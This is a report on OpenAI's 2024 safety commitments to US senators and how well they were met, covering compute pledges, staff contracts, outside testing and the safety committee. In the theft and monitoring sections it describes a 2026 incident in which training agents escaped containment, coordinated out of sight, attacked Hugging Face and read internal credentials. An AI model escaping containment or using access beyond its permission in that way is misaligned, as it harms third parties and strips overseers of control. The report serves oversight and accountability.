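# OpenAI's 2024 safety pledges to US senators and the US AI Safety Institute, and what was delivered

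## Why senators wrote to OpenAI in July 2024

In July and August 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, made safety promises to five United States senators and to the public. It said it would devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research over several years, and would not enforce contract terms that forbid current or former staff to criticise the company, except where both sides had accepted such a ban (NDTV, 2024). It also told the senators that employees had channels for raising concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the federal standards agency NIST, would get early access to its next major model. Congress had passed no comprehensive AI safety law, so the public depended largely on what companies volunteered. These promises matter because outsiders could check them, at least in part.

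OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and its stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a single AI system as capable as a person. In July 2023 it joined other AI companies in promising the White House that they would test new models for safety. The White House meant these voluntary commitments to last until regulation replaced them. By the spring of 2024 OpenAI was also competing hard with Google over products. According to Fortune (2024), it timed its demonstration of GPT-4o, a model that works with speech and images as well as text, to draw attention away from a Google event later that week.

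*Compute* is the capacity to train, test and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that OpenAI's leaders divided compute among teams in a budget they revised every quarter. A research team's share limited how many experiments it could run and how large they could be.

*Vested equity* is company shares, or units that behave like shares, that an employee has already earned as pay. OpenAI was not listed on a stock market, so staff could turn equity into cash mainly through *tender offers*, organised sales in which investors buy from employees. A *non-disparagement agreement* is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, it can cover opinions and facts that are already public.

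A *pre-deployment evaluation* is a test of a model's abilities and risks before its public release. Evaluators might check whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon or develop a new kind of cyberattack. A bad result is of little use if nobody has time to fix the model or hold it back.

### The resignations of May 2024

The dispute that reached the Senate began in November 2023, when the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, chief scientist and board member, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part, and Altman came back. Sutskever left the board and never returned to work.

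Sutskever had also led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. OpenAI formed the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and it made the 20 percent promise when it announced the team.

Both men left on 14 May 2024, the day after GPT-4o launched. In a warm farewell, Sutskever expressed confidence that the company would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). That message is a poor guide to his opinion of the leadership. Two years later, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had spent about a year collecting evidence for the board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" (Reuters, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*). The testimony concerns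 the period before the November 2023 vote and does not establish why he left six months after it.

Leike was blunter. Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI exec calls out Sam Altman for choosing 'shiny products'* (2024) reported that he first posted only the words "I resigned", then gave his reasons three days later, on Friday 17 May. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a breaking point. He said that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had at times struggled to get compute. His complaint was about what the company funded and in what order, not the release of a particular dangerous model, so the compute promise became the obvious thing to ask about.

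OpenAI then told the remaining members of the Superalignment team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. OpenAI had promised this team 20 percent of its compute, but half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had not received the promised compute by then. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research groups, a change that had begun "weeks ago", as Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported. Google and Meta had spread out their own safety staff in similar reorganisations, and the companies argued that safety work does better throughout a company than in a separate team. Critics replied that a dedicated team is the surest way to get resources and a place in leadership decisions.

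Altman answered that Leike was "right we have a lot more to do". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then wrote in a longer post, signed by him and Altman, that the company was willing to delay releases over safety concerns. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development more than theories about how to control future ones.

By May, OpenAI had already lost at least six other safety researchers in recent months, by Kahn's count. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". The news site Vox had also reported that, under OpenAI's exit contracts, departing staff could lose their vested equity if they criticised the company. In late August, Fortune (2024) listed eight further researchers who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman.

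### The "Right to Warn" letter and the GPT-4o tests

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

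They argue that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders do not about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. The companies have only weak obligations to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments supervise the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, but broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower law mainly covers illegal conduct, and many of the risks come from lawful practices, so an employee who reported a reckless but lawful practice might have no protection.

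The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

- no agreements that bar criticism over risks, and no retaliation against critics through their vested economic benefits
- a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation
- a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also speak to the public so long as they protect trade secrets
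- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last demand would require the most of a company, since it would excuse some breaches of confidentiality. The signers limited this demand by accepting that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed.

On 12 July, The Washington Post reported, in an article the Sun Journal reprinted, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to rush a new testing protocol for GPT-4o to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders, according to three people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the model was safe to release, and added, "We basically failed at the process."

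The protocol came from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for rating how dangerous a model's abilities are and setting the safeguards each rating requires. GPT-4o was the first major model to which it applied, and testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February and later signed the June letter, had separately described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

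OpenAI denied that the tests were inadequate. Its spokesperson Lindsey Held said that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously in the company's defense, said that the team had held dry runs in the weeks before, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the internal Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results. In April the team had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. He said that one week had been enough, but that the timing had been "squeezed" and the company was rethinking its approach.

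The two accounts agree on most of the facts. Testing took one week, under a fixed launch date, and people on both sides thought this was a bad way to work. They disagree about whether the week was sufficient. The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, although it would have helped only if the testers had time to notice a problem. The employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the episode is evidence about OpenAI's process and very little evidence that the model was dangerous. Fortune, also citing unnamed sources, later reported that pressure to ship GPT-4o and then a newer model, o1, strained the research and safety teams.

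Outsiders could not settle the matter because OpenAI ran the tests under its own rules. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, described the general problem to the Post: "We have no meaningful assurances that internal policies are being faithfully followed." The next day the paper reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI's staff agreements to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets.

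### The twelve questions

Nine days later, on 22 July, five senators wrote to Altman and asked for answers by 13 August. Brian Schatz of Hawaii led the group, which included Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. All are Democrats except King, an independent. The senators gave two reasons for writing in the letter, which the Office of Senator Schatz (2024) published. Press reports had raised doubts about OpenAI's safety and employment practices, and OpenAI was working with national security and defence agencies on tools to protect critical infrastructure, so its weaknesses could become the government's. The senators cited newspapers, OpenAI's own pages and a White House fact sheet in their footnotes, and claimed no inside information.

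The senators' first question was whether OpenAI planned to honour its earlier public pledge to devote "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, they wanted to know what steps the company had taken or would take. If not, they asked what percentage it was devoting to safety research. The weakness of the question was that OpenAI could answer yes and describe its steps without giving a figure. The senators also worded the pledge more loosely than OpenAI had. In July 2023 the company had offered "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but the senators mentioned neither the cut-off date nor the four years. A fifth of the chips that OpenAI had secured by mid-2023 is much less than a fifth of everything it came to own later.

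In question 2, the senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI "will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements for current and former employees". That wording would still let OpenAI leave such terms in contracts without enforcing them, and former employees who never heard of the change might go on obeying them. It would also allow non-disparagement agreements of fixed length.

Question 3 went further, asking OpenAI to commit to "removing any other provisions from employment agreements" with which it could "penalize employees who publicly raise concerns about company practices". The senators gave the example of "the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity" in tender offers. These offers were the only regular chance to sell, so an employee shut out of them could keep every share and still lose most of the shares' practical value. If OpenAI refused to make the commitment,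 the senators asked it to explain why and to describe what stopped it from using such terms against whistleblowers.

In question 4, the senators also asked whether staff had procedures for raising cybersecurity and safety concerns, what happened to those concerns, and whether employees had raised any about cybersecurity. OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers requires them to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a safe channel. In question 6, the senators asked whether OpenAI did the same and to whom its channels reported. These questions overlap with the first two demands of the June open letter, but the senators did not ask about the letter's demand to protect people who publish confidential information as a last resort.

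**Testing before release.** In questions 7 and 8, the senators asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and whether it planned to involve them in its testing and governance, for instance on its safety and security committee. In question 9, they asked whether OpenAI would commit to making "its next foundation model available to U.S. Government agencies" for "pre-deployment testing, review, analysis, and assessment". A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which a company builds many products. The senators did not specify an agency, how long before release the access should begin, or what should happen if the testers found something wrong, so OpenAI could agree without giving anyone the power to delay a launch.

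The senators also asked how OpenAI protects its models and research from theft by criminals or foreign adversaries (question 5). They asked how it monitors its models after release, what misuse it had seen, and how large a problem must grow before the monitoring is likely to catch it (question 10). They asked whether the company would publish assessments of the impact of models already in use (question 11), and requested documentation of how it planned to meet its 2023 commitments to the White House (question 12).

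### What the letter could compel

OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, because the five senators wrote as individuals and did not invoke a committee or a subpoena, a formal order to hand over records or testify. Members of Congress may investigate on their own initiative, but they generally cannot compel cooperation without the backing of a committee or the full chamber, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) explains. The Justice Department's *Authority of Individual Members of Congress to Conduct Oversight* (2017) takes a narrower view of members' authority, but it also concludes that they can expect only voluntary cooperation from officials and private persons.

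Rapallo (2026), a lawyer who spent more than twenty years as a congressional investigator, writes that even a committee chair's request is unenforceable until a subpoena follows. A committee can vote to issue a subpoena, and some chairs can do so alone. If the recipient still refuses, the full House or Senate can vote to refer the case to federal prosecutors for contempt or to authorise a civil suit, but rarely does so.

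Congress also could not have compelled the commitments that the senators requested in their four questions about compute, non-disparagement, tender offers and government testing. A subpoena can produce only records and testimony about what a company has done.

Such a letter can make it risky for a company not to reply. Rapallo notes that companies regularly answer Congress without a subpoena, partly because they may want to avoid what could come next. In a two-year inquiry into drug prices, a House committee obtained 1.5 million pages of non-public documents without issuing a single subpoena. OpenAI had particular reason to cooperate because it was seeking the government's trust and business. A written reply would also put the company's commitments on the record, where anyone could later compare them with its conduct.

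Stephen Kohn, the lawyer for the OpenAI whistleblowers, called the senators' requests "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect on employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted Congress to exercise real oversight. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied for binding rules, praised the senators but observed that companies had not always honoured their voluntary commitments.

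Senator Grassley (2024), a Republican with a long interest in whistleblowers, also wrote to Altman on 1 August about OpenAI's non-disclosure terms. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, sent another letter later that month. OpenAI had already answered the five senators on 31 July, thirteen days before their deadline.

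## What OpenAI's reply answered and what it left out

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed the reply, which was at least six pages long. He told the senators that OpenAI was "dedicated to implementing rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*, then described the company's rules and internal bodies.

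The Washington Post posted a copy of the letter online. Warren and Trahan quoted several passages when they wrote to Altman on 8 August, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, quoted others in a critique. These passages and NDTV's report cover questions 1 to 4, 6, 8 and 9, but not 5, 7, 10, 11 or 12, so the table leaves those five open. The other verdicts apply to the answer OpenAI gave in July 2024, not to what it did later.

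| The senators' question | OpenAI's answer | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI honour its pledge of 20 percent of compute for safety, and by what steps? | It still upholds a promise of at least 20 percent of the compute it "had secured", over several years | In part. It confirms the pledge but gives no steps |
| 2. Will it refrain from enforcing permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, for current and former staff, unless the agreement is mutual | Yes, with that exception |
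| 3. Will it remove other terms that could punish critics, such as exclusion from tender offers? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity, will not do so, and has updated its documents | In part. Nothing on tender offers |
| 4. Can staff raise safety and cybersecurity concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | They can use an anonymous Integrity Line, and the employee handbook lists other routes | In part. Nothing on whether staff had raised such concerns |
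| 5. How does it prevent the theft of models and research? | No quoted passage | Open |
| 6. Does it ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a channel, as it requires of suppliers, and who receives the reports? | The handbook prohibits retaliation and allows reports to any government agency | In part. The quoted passages do not name who receives reports |
| 7. Do independent experts test its systems before release? | No quoted passage | Open |
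| 8. Will independent experts take part in its testing and governance? | Its new Safety and Security Committee is reviewing its processes and policies | In part. OpenAI's own directors, Altman among them, led the committee |
| 9. Will it commit to giving US agencies its next foundation model for testing before release? | It is "moving towards an agreement" to give US AISI early access to its next model | In part. It states an intention and stops short of a commitment |
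| 10. How does it monitor models after release, and what has it found? | No quoted passage | Open |
| 11. Will it publish retrospective impact assessments? | No quoted passage | Open |
| 12. How does it plan to meet its White House commitments? | No quoted passage | Open |

OpenAI came closest to a plain yes when the senators asked it to confirm something it had already announced, and was much less forthcoming when they asked for steps, numbers or an account of past complaints.

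### Altman's post the next day

Altman covered three of the same subjects on X on 1 August, and his wording differed from Kwon's in ways that matter.

Kwon had limited the compute promise to resources that OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, to be used "over a multi-year period". Altman dropped both limits. He wrote that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety, as quoted in LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Shares Major Safety Commitments* (2024). Readers could easily have taken this to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had. Both men said the promise covered safety work across the whole company, which critics dispute.

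On government testing, Altman used the senators' term, "foundation model", and said OpenAI would work with US AISI to "push forward the science of AI evaluations". The senators had asked for testing and review before deployment, which is closer to an inspection. Altman's phrase would fit a research partnership in which the government learns how to test models but has no say over their release. Some of the press reported a bigger promise. VentureBeat wrote that the next major model "will first go to the U.S. government for safety checks", and The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* put the access in the present tense, although Altman had described only work on an agreement.

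In his post, Altman was franker than Kwon about equity. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. Altman said that in May the company had voided provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity, which conceded that it had once had that power. But he left out the exception for mutual non-disparagement agreements, the Integrity Line, and the Safety and Security Committee. Someone who read only his post would have thought the pledges on compute and criticism were broader than the ones Kwon had made to the senators.

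### Stein-Perlman's criticism and the case for OpenAI

Within days, Stein-Perlman complained that OpenAI had ignored all the important questions and instead boasted about loosely related safety work. He cared most about questions 3 and 9, the part of question 4 about cybersecurity complaints, and possibly question 6.

Stein-Perlman is right that OpenAI evaded question 3. The senators had asked about tender offers by name, and Kwon replied that OpenAI did not cancel equity. Stein-Perlman also found this odd, because he thought OpenAI had little reason to exclude anyone and would have gained by saying that it would not. The silence on cybersecurity complaints is easier to excuse, since a company might reasonably hesitate to describe its weak points in a letter that was bound to become public, but OpenAI could still have said whether there had been any complaints. Stein-Perlman goes too far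 in saying that OpenAI ignored question 9. Kwon did not make the commitment the senators wanted, but he told them that an agreement with US AISI was on the way.

In OpenAI's favor, it had no obligation to answer the senators, yet it replied almost two weeks early in a letter signed by a senior officer. It had already announced the compute and non-disparagement pledges, but the letter put them together in writing to Congress. Warren and Trahan quoted the letter back to OpenAI eight days later. Kwon had written that a Deployment Safety Board would "approve decisions to deploy models above a certain capability threshold", so they asked what the threshold was and how the board decided. Their questions were reasonable because in 2022 Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it. They also asked whether US AISI would have the authority to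 delay or stop a release.

The early reply cuts the other way too. With thirteen days in hand, OpenAI cannot have left out tender offers for want of time.

### Protecting models from theft

In question 5, the senators cited a New York Times report of 4 July 2024 on a hack of OpenAI, but the security failure that later alarmed Congress most came from inside the company.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by advocates at two non-profits who criticised OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has pieced together the public record of an incident at OpenAI. In May 2026, models that OpenAI was training escaped their sealed environment and reached the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own) exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers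 share AI models, and copied several of its private code repositories. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face had made it public.

An intruder with administrator access and hundreds of credentials would be well placed to try to steal an OpenAI model. Nobody in this account stole one, but the episode gives little reason to think that OpenAI would have quickly noticed an attempt.

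OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lacked security controls for models whose abilities reach the "critical" level. The company had said it would add them before any model got there, but it had not done so by August 2026, when it judged that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, might have critical abilities in cyberattack. It introduced encryption and stronger protection for Astra's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would copy. On 18 August it announced that it would revise the framework and slow its training in the meantime. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI with recognising the problem but objects that it was improvising safeguards the framework should already have contained.

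On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar sent OpenAI questions about the incident. In a follow-up letter, he complained that the company had not said what happened to the data its models took, or whether it would commit to guardrails against a repeat. Like the senators who wrote to OpenAI two years earlier, Casar had no subpoena and did not get answers to some of his main questions.

### Outside testers

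OpenAI could have answered question 7 with a yes. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups have evaluated early versions of its models since GPT-4, which came out more than a year before the senators wrote. For GPT-5, they looked at cyberattacks, the planning of laboratory work, and whether the model would deceive its overseers. Some testers received versions with fewer safeguards so they could see the model's underlying capabilities. Others could read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering. OpenAI offers to pay testers and says that payment never depends on the result.

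The contracts require testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work, and OpenAI treats the output of an unreleased model as confidential. A tester who found something alarming before a launch would therefore need the company's permission to tell the public. OpenAI says it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved several reports, including one on GPT-5 by METR, which measures how much AI systems can do on their own.

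OpenAI's legal obligations on third-party testing are weaker than its voluntary ones. In its voluntary Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations and on stress tests of its safeguards. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a Californian law on advanced AI. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this second framework, but Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI wrote there only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

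The Hugging Face attack further strained outside scrutiny. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated with OpenAI's cooperation. Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote to Altman that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. He asked whether it had refused the investigators anything. The following month OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work with independent safety organisations as they used to. Their letter gives one side of a dispute, and in it they deny being the source of a press leak. But Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, so his dismissal was likely to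 worry people in similar roles.

Meanwhile, on 12 September 2026, Altman made a new pledge to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Under the terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encourages models to undermine human control, whether models do so in tests or when used within the company, and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning.

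This arrangement is much deeper than the pre-release testing the senators asked about, but shallower than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that the industry has no standards yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of groups but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

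OpenAI has agreed that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This term is a clear improvement on the earlier contracts, because it should at least let outsiders learn what the assessors could not see.

### The Safety and Security Committee

When the senators asked in question 8 about independent experts in OpenAI's governance, the Safety and Security Committee was two months old. OpenAI (2024) had set it up to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety and security decisions. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, led it with Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Kwon cited the committee to reassure the senators, but Altman was the chief executive whose decisions it was supposed to examine.

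Altman left OpenAI's safety committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee also gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and to delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

These powers gained legal backing in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. They made Kolter's oversight a key part of their agreements with OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). The committee now belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release. Kolter may sit only on the nonprofit's board. On safety and security,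 the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

The committee has used its powers. Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He also said that requests for more information had delayed other releases, and that he had met no pushback. OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee intervened, and it has not published the contract that defines the committee's right of approval.

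Not For Private Gain counts the testimony in OpenAI's favour, but doubts that the committee can oversee the company effectively. Its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation that followed the attack on Hugging Face, but it is not publicly known whether the committee had heard of the earlier escapes before the attack. Blumenthal asked Altman when the committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had ever rejected its recommendations.

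On 9 September, the day Blumenthal wrote, Paul Christiano published a statement on joining the committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models at US AISI, now CAISI. He still advises CAISI but, according to the OpenAI Foundation, will stay out of its work on OpenAI and its model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

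He will observe the company's board without a vote. He appears to be the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board, which the agreements required by late October 2026. Of the governance issues the senators raised, OpenAI has moved furthest on the committee's membership. The chief executive was originally one of the committee's leaders, but it now has a chair from outside the company's board and a member who openly doubts the industry's safeguards.

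### Monitoring and retrospective assessments

OpenAI has issued periodic reports on accounts it banned for misuse, and its *Safety* news page lists a community safety report dated 30 October 2026, published with new protections for teenagers. These reports partly answer question 10, in which the senators asked what patterns of misuse the company had seen.

They had also asked how large a problem must become before OpenAI is likely to catch it. The best evidence so far, from the events of 2026, is not encouraging. According to Blumenthal's letter, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. As early as May, an OpenAI team noticed agents talking to one another on an improvised message board but did not understand what it meant. The company had software to monitor its models' chains of thought,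 but acknowledged that it had not used it on the evaluations involved in the attack. The researchers who found the German site think OpenAI knew about it by June and cut off access. If so, the company took longer to disclose the problem than to detect it.

All of this concerned models that OpenAI was training and testing. OpenAI may monitor ChatGPT much better, since it has far more practice there.

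OpenAI has made no known commitment to publish retrospective assessments of the models people already use, the subject of question 11. It has published accounts of particular failures, including a technical report on the Hugging Face attack in August 2026. An impact assessment would be a larger undertaking because it would also have to cover the ordinary effects of a widely used product.

### The White House commitments

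In question 12, the senators asked for documents showing how OpenAI planned to meet its July 2023 promises. These included outside testing before release, which overlaps with question 7, and protection for unreleased model weights, which overlaps with question 5. OpenAI has a fair record on outside testing. The events of 2026 count against its record on security, even though no theft of weights is known.

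Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI said its embedded assessors fulfilled what it had agreed to under a "White House Accord", and he finds that plausible. This is at best indirect evidence on question 12, because the senators had asked for a plan to meet the 2023 commitments, and OpenAI announced the assessors more than three years after making those commitments.

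## The promise of 20 percent of compute for safety

The compute pledge is the only promise in OpenAI's reply that includes a number, but it is hard to check. OpenAI has never published the total amount of compute to which the 20 percent applies, and it worded the promise in three different ways between July 2023 and August 2024. The first version appeared in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the Superalignment team.

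| Wording | Twenty percent of what | Over what period | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 5 July 2023 | The compute "secured to date" | "the next four years" | "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" |
| Kwon's reply letter, 31 July 2024 | What OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023 | "a multi-year period" | AI safety, across the company |
| Altman's post, 1 August 2024 | "the computing resources" | None given | "safety efforts across the entire company" |

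The size of the promise depends mostly on what the 20 percent is a share of. The 2023 pledge and Kwon's letter used a fixed amount of compute, but Altman left out the date, so the amount in his version grows with every new data centre. His sentence did begin "as we said last july", as NDTV reproduced it, so a careful reader could have traced it to the older, smaller promise. Windows Central, in *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, reported that the company would allocate "up to 20%" of its computing resources, although Altman had said "at least".

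Even the 2023 base is uncertain. "Secured" could mean only the chips that OpenAI was already using, or it could include capacity that suppliers had contracted to deliver later. The phrase "over the next four years" comes right after "secured to date" and could describe either the spending or the supply. The South China Morning Post wrote in 2023 of "the compute power it has secured over the next four years". On that reading, the base would include everything OpenAI had already arranged to receive up to mid-2027, but not later deals.

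The period for the promise became vaguer each time. The four years in the original announcement end in July 2027. Kwon's "multi-year period" has no end date, but he also wrote that OpenAI continued to uphold the 2023 commitment, so it is fair to hold the company to the original deadline. Altman gave no period.

The purpose also widened, from aligning AI much smarter than people to AI safety in general, which includes the filters that stop ChatGPT from giving dangerous answers. In their letter, the senators had asked about "research on AI safety", but Altman promised compute for "safety efforts", a term that also covers work other than research, such as running those filters.

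### What a fifth could amount to

OpenAI has not published the figures needed to calculate the real amounts, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose OpenAI held C chips in July 2023 and its fleet doubled every year, giving it C chips in the first year, then 2C, 4C and 8C. If C chips running for one year supply one "C-year" of compute, the whole fleet would supply 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 C-years over the four years of the pledge.

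| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute in those years |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips, spread out at 5 percent a year | 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 C-years | 1.3 percent |
| A fifth of the July 2023 chips in every year | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 C-years | 5.3 percent |
| A fifth of the whole fleet in every year | 0.2 × 15 = 3 C-years | 20 percent |

The first two readings fit both the 2023 wording and Kwon's wording. Most people would take the third reading from Altman's post, and it implies fifteen times as much compute as the first.

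The first reading treats the promised compute as a fixed total that the company can deliver in instalments, which the 2023 announcement does not rule out. One person familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team never learned whether it was due 20 percent each year, 5 percent each year, or an amount that varied from year to year.

Under the second reading, the number of chips for safety research would never change, but as the fleet doubled each year, their share of it would fall from a fifth in the first year to a tenth in the second, a twentieth in the third and 2.5 percent in the fourth. If the fleet tripled every year instead, it would supply 40 C-years in all, and the two smaller readings would come to 2 percent and 0.5 percent of the total. A company that expected to grow quickly could therefore make a promise like this while committing a small share of its total compute,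 provided it kept the original base.

The uneven schedule, usually called back-loading, provides little compute at first and most of it near the end. Kahn's source described a version with "1% or 2% for the first three years" and the bulk in the fourth. On the smallest reading, a total of 0.2 C-years, providing 1 percent of C a year for three years would deliver 0.03 C-years and leave 0.17 for the fourth. That is 17 percent of the original chips but only about 2 percent of the fourth-year fleet. Even on the second reading, a company that had delivered nothing for three years could provide the full 0.8 C-years by setting aside a tenth of its fleet in the fourth.

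There is a reasonable argument for using most of the compute late in the pledge period. OpenAI's 2023 plan was first to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, and then to "use vast amounts of compute to scale our efforts", so the second stage would naturally need the most. The argument is weaker if the company refuses the researchers what they need for the first stage, and compute that arrives in 2027 can't help with the models OpenAI trained and released before then. But the wording of the pledge allows the delay, so nobody can say for certain until July 2027 that OpenAI has broken the pledge in its narrowest form.

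### Whether the promise was for one team

Kwon told the senators that OpenAI had meant the pledge from the start to cover safety work "across our company", and not the work of one team alone. He was claiming both that teams other than Superalignment could draw on the compute and that any kind of safety work could count.

He had the stronger argument about teams. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that "we expect many teams to contribute", from developing new methods to using them in products. That statement appeared next to the 20 percent pledge, and AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quoted it a day later.

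OpenAI had nonetheless encouraged people to think that the compute was for the team. One sentence at the top of the announcement said that OpenAI was "starting a new team" and dedicating the compute "to this effort". Someone who read only that sentence would have concluded that the team was getting the compute, as did the people who later spoke to Kahn about the team. Leike posted at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount". He also left out that the 20 percent was of the compute secured by July 2023, so the shorthand that later misled readers of Altman's post was in use inside OpenAI from the first week.

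Kwon's second claim is much harder to reconcile with the announcement. OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and it described the new team's research as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on misuse, disinformation, bias, economic disruption and overreliance. If that existing work could also count towards the 20 percent, OpenAI might have been promising, in part, to continue work it was already doing.

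For some projects, a defender of OpenAI could reasonably argue that the two kinds of work overlap. The company also wrote that it could use today's models to study many of the problems of future ones, so a project on making a current model more honest might belong to both. This argument doesn't cover work on economic disruption or bias, which OpenAI itself had listed as separate.

The most accurate reading is that OpenAI pledged the compute to superintelligence alignment work by any team. Kwon correctly denied that the pledge was to a single team, but he was wrong to say that it had always covered safety work in general.

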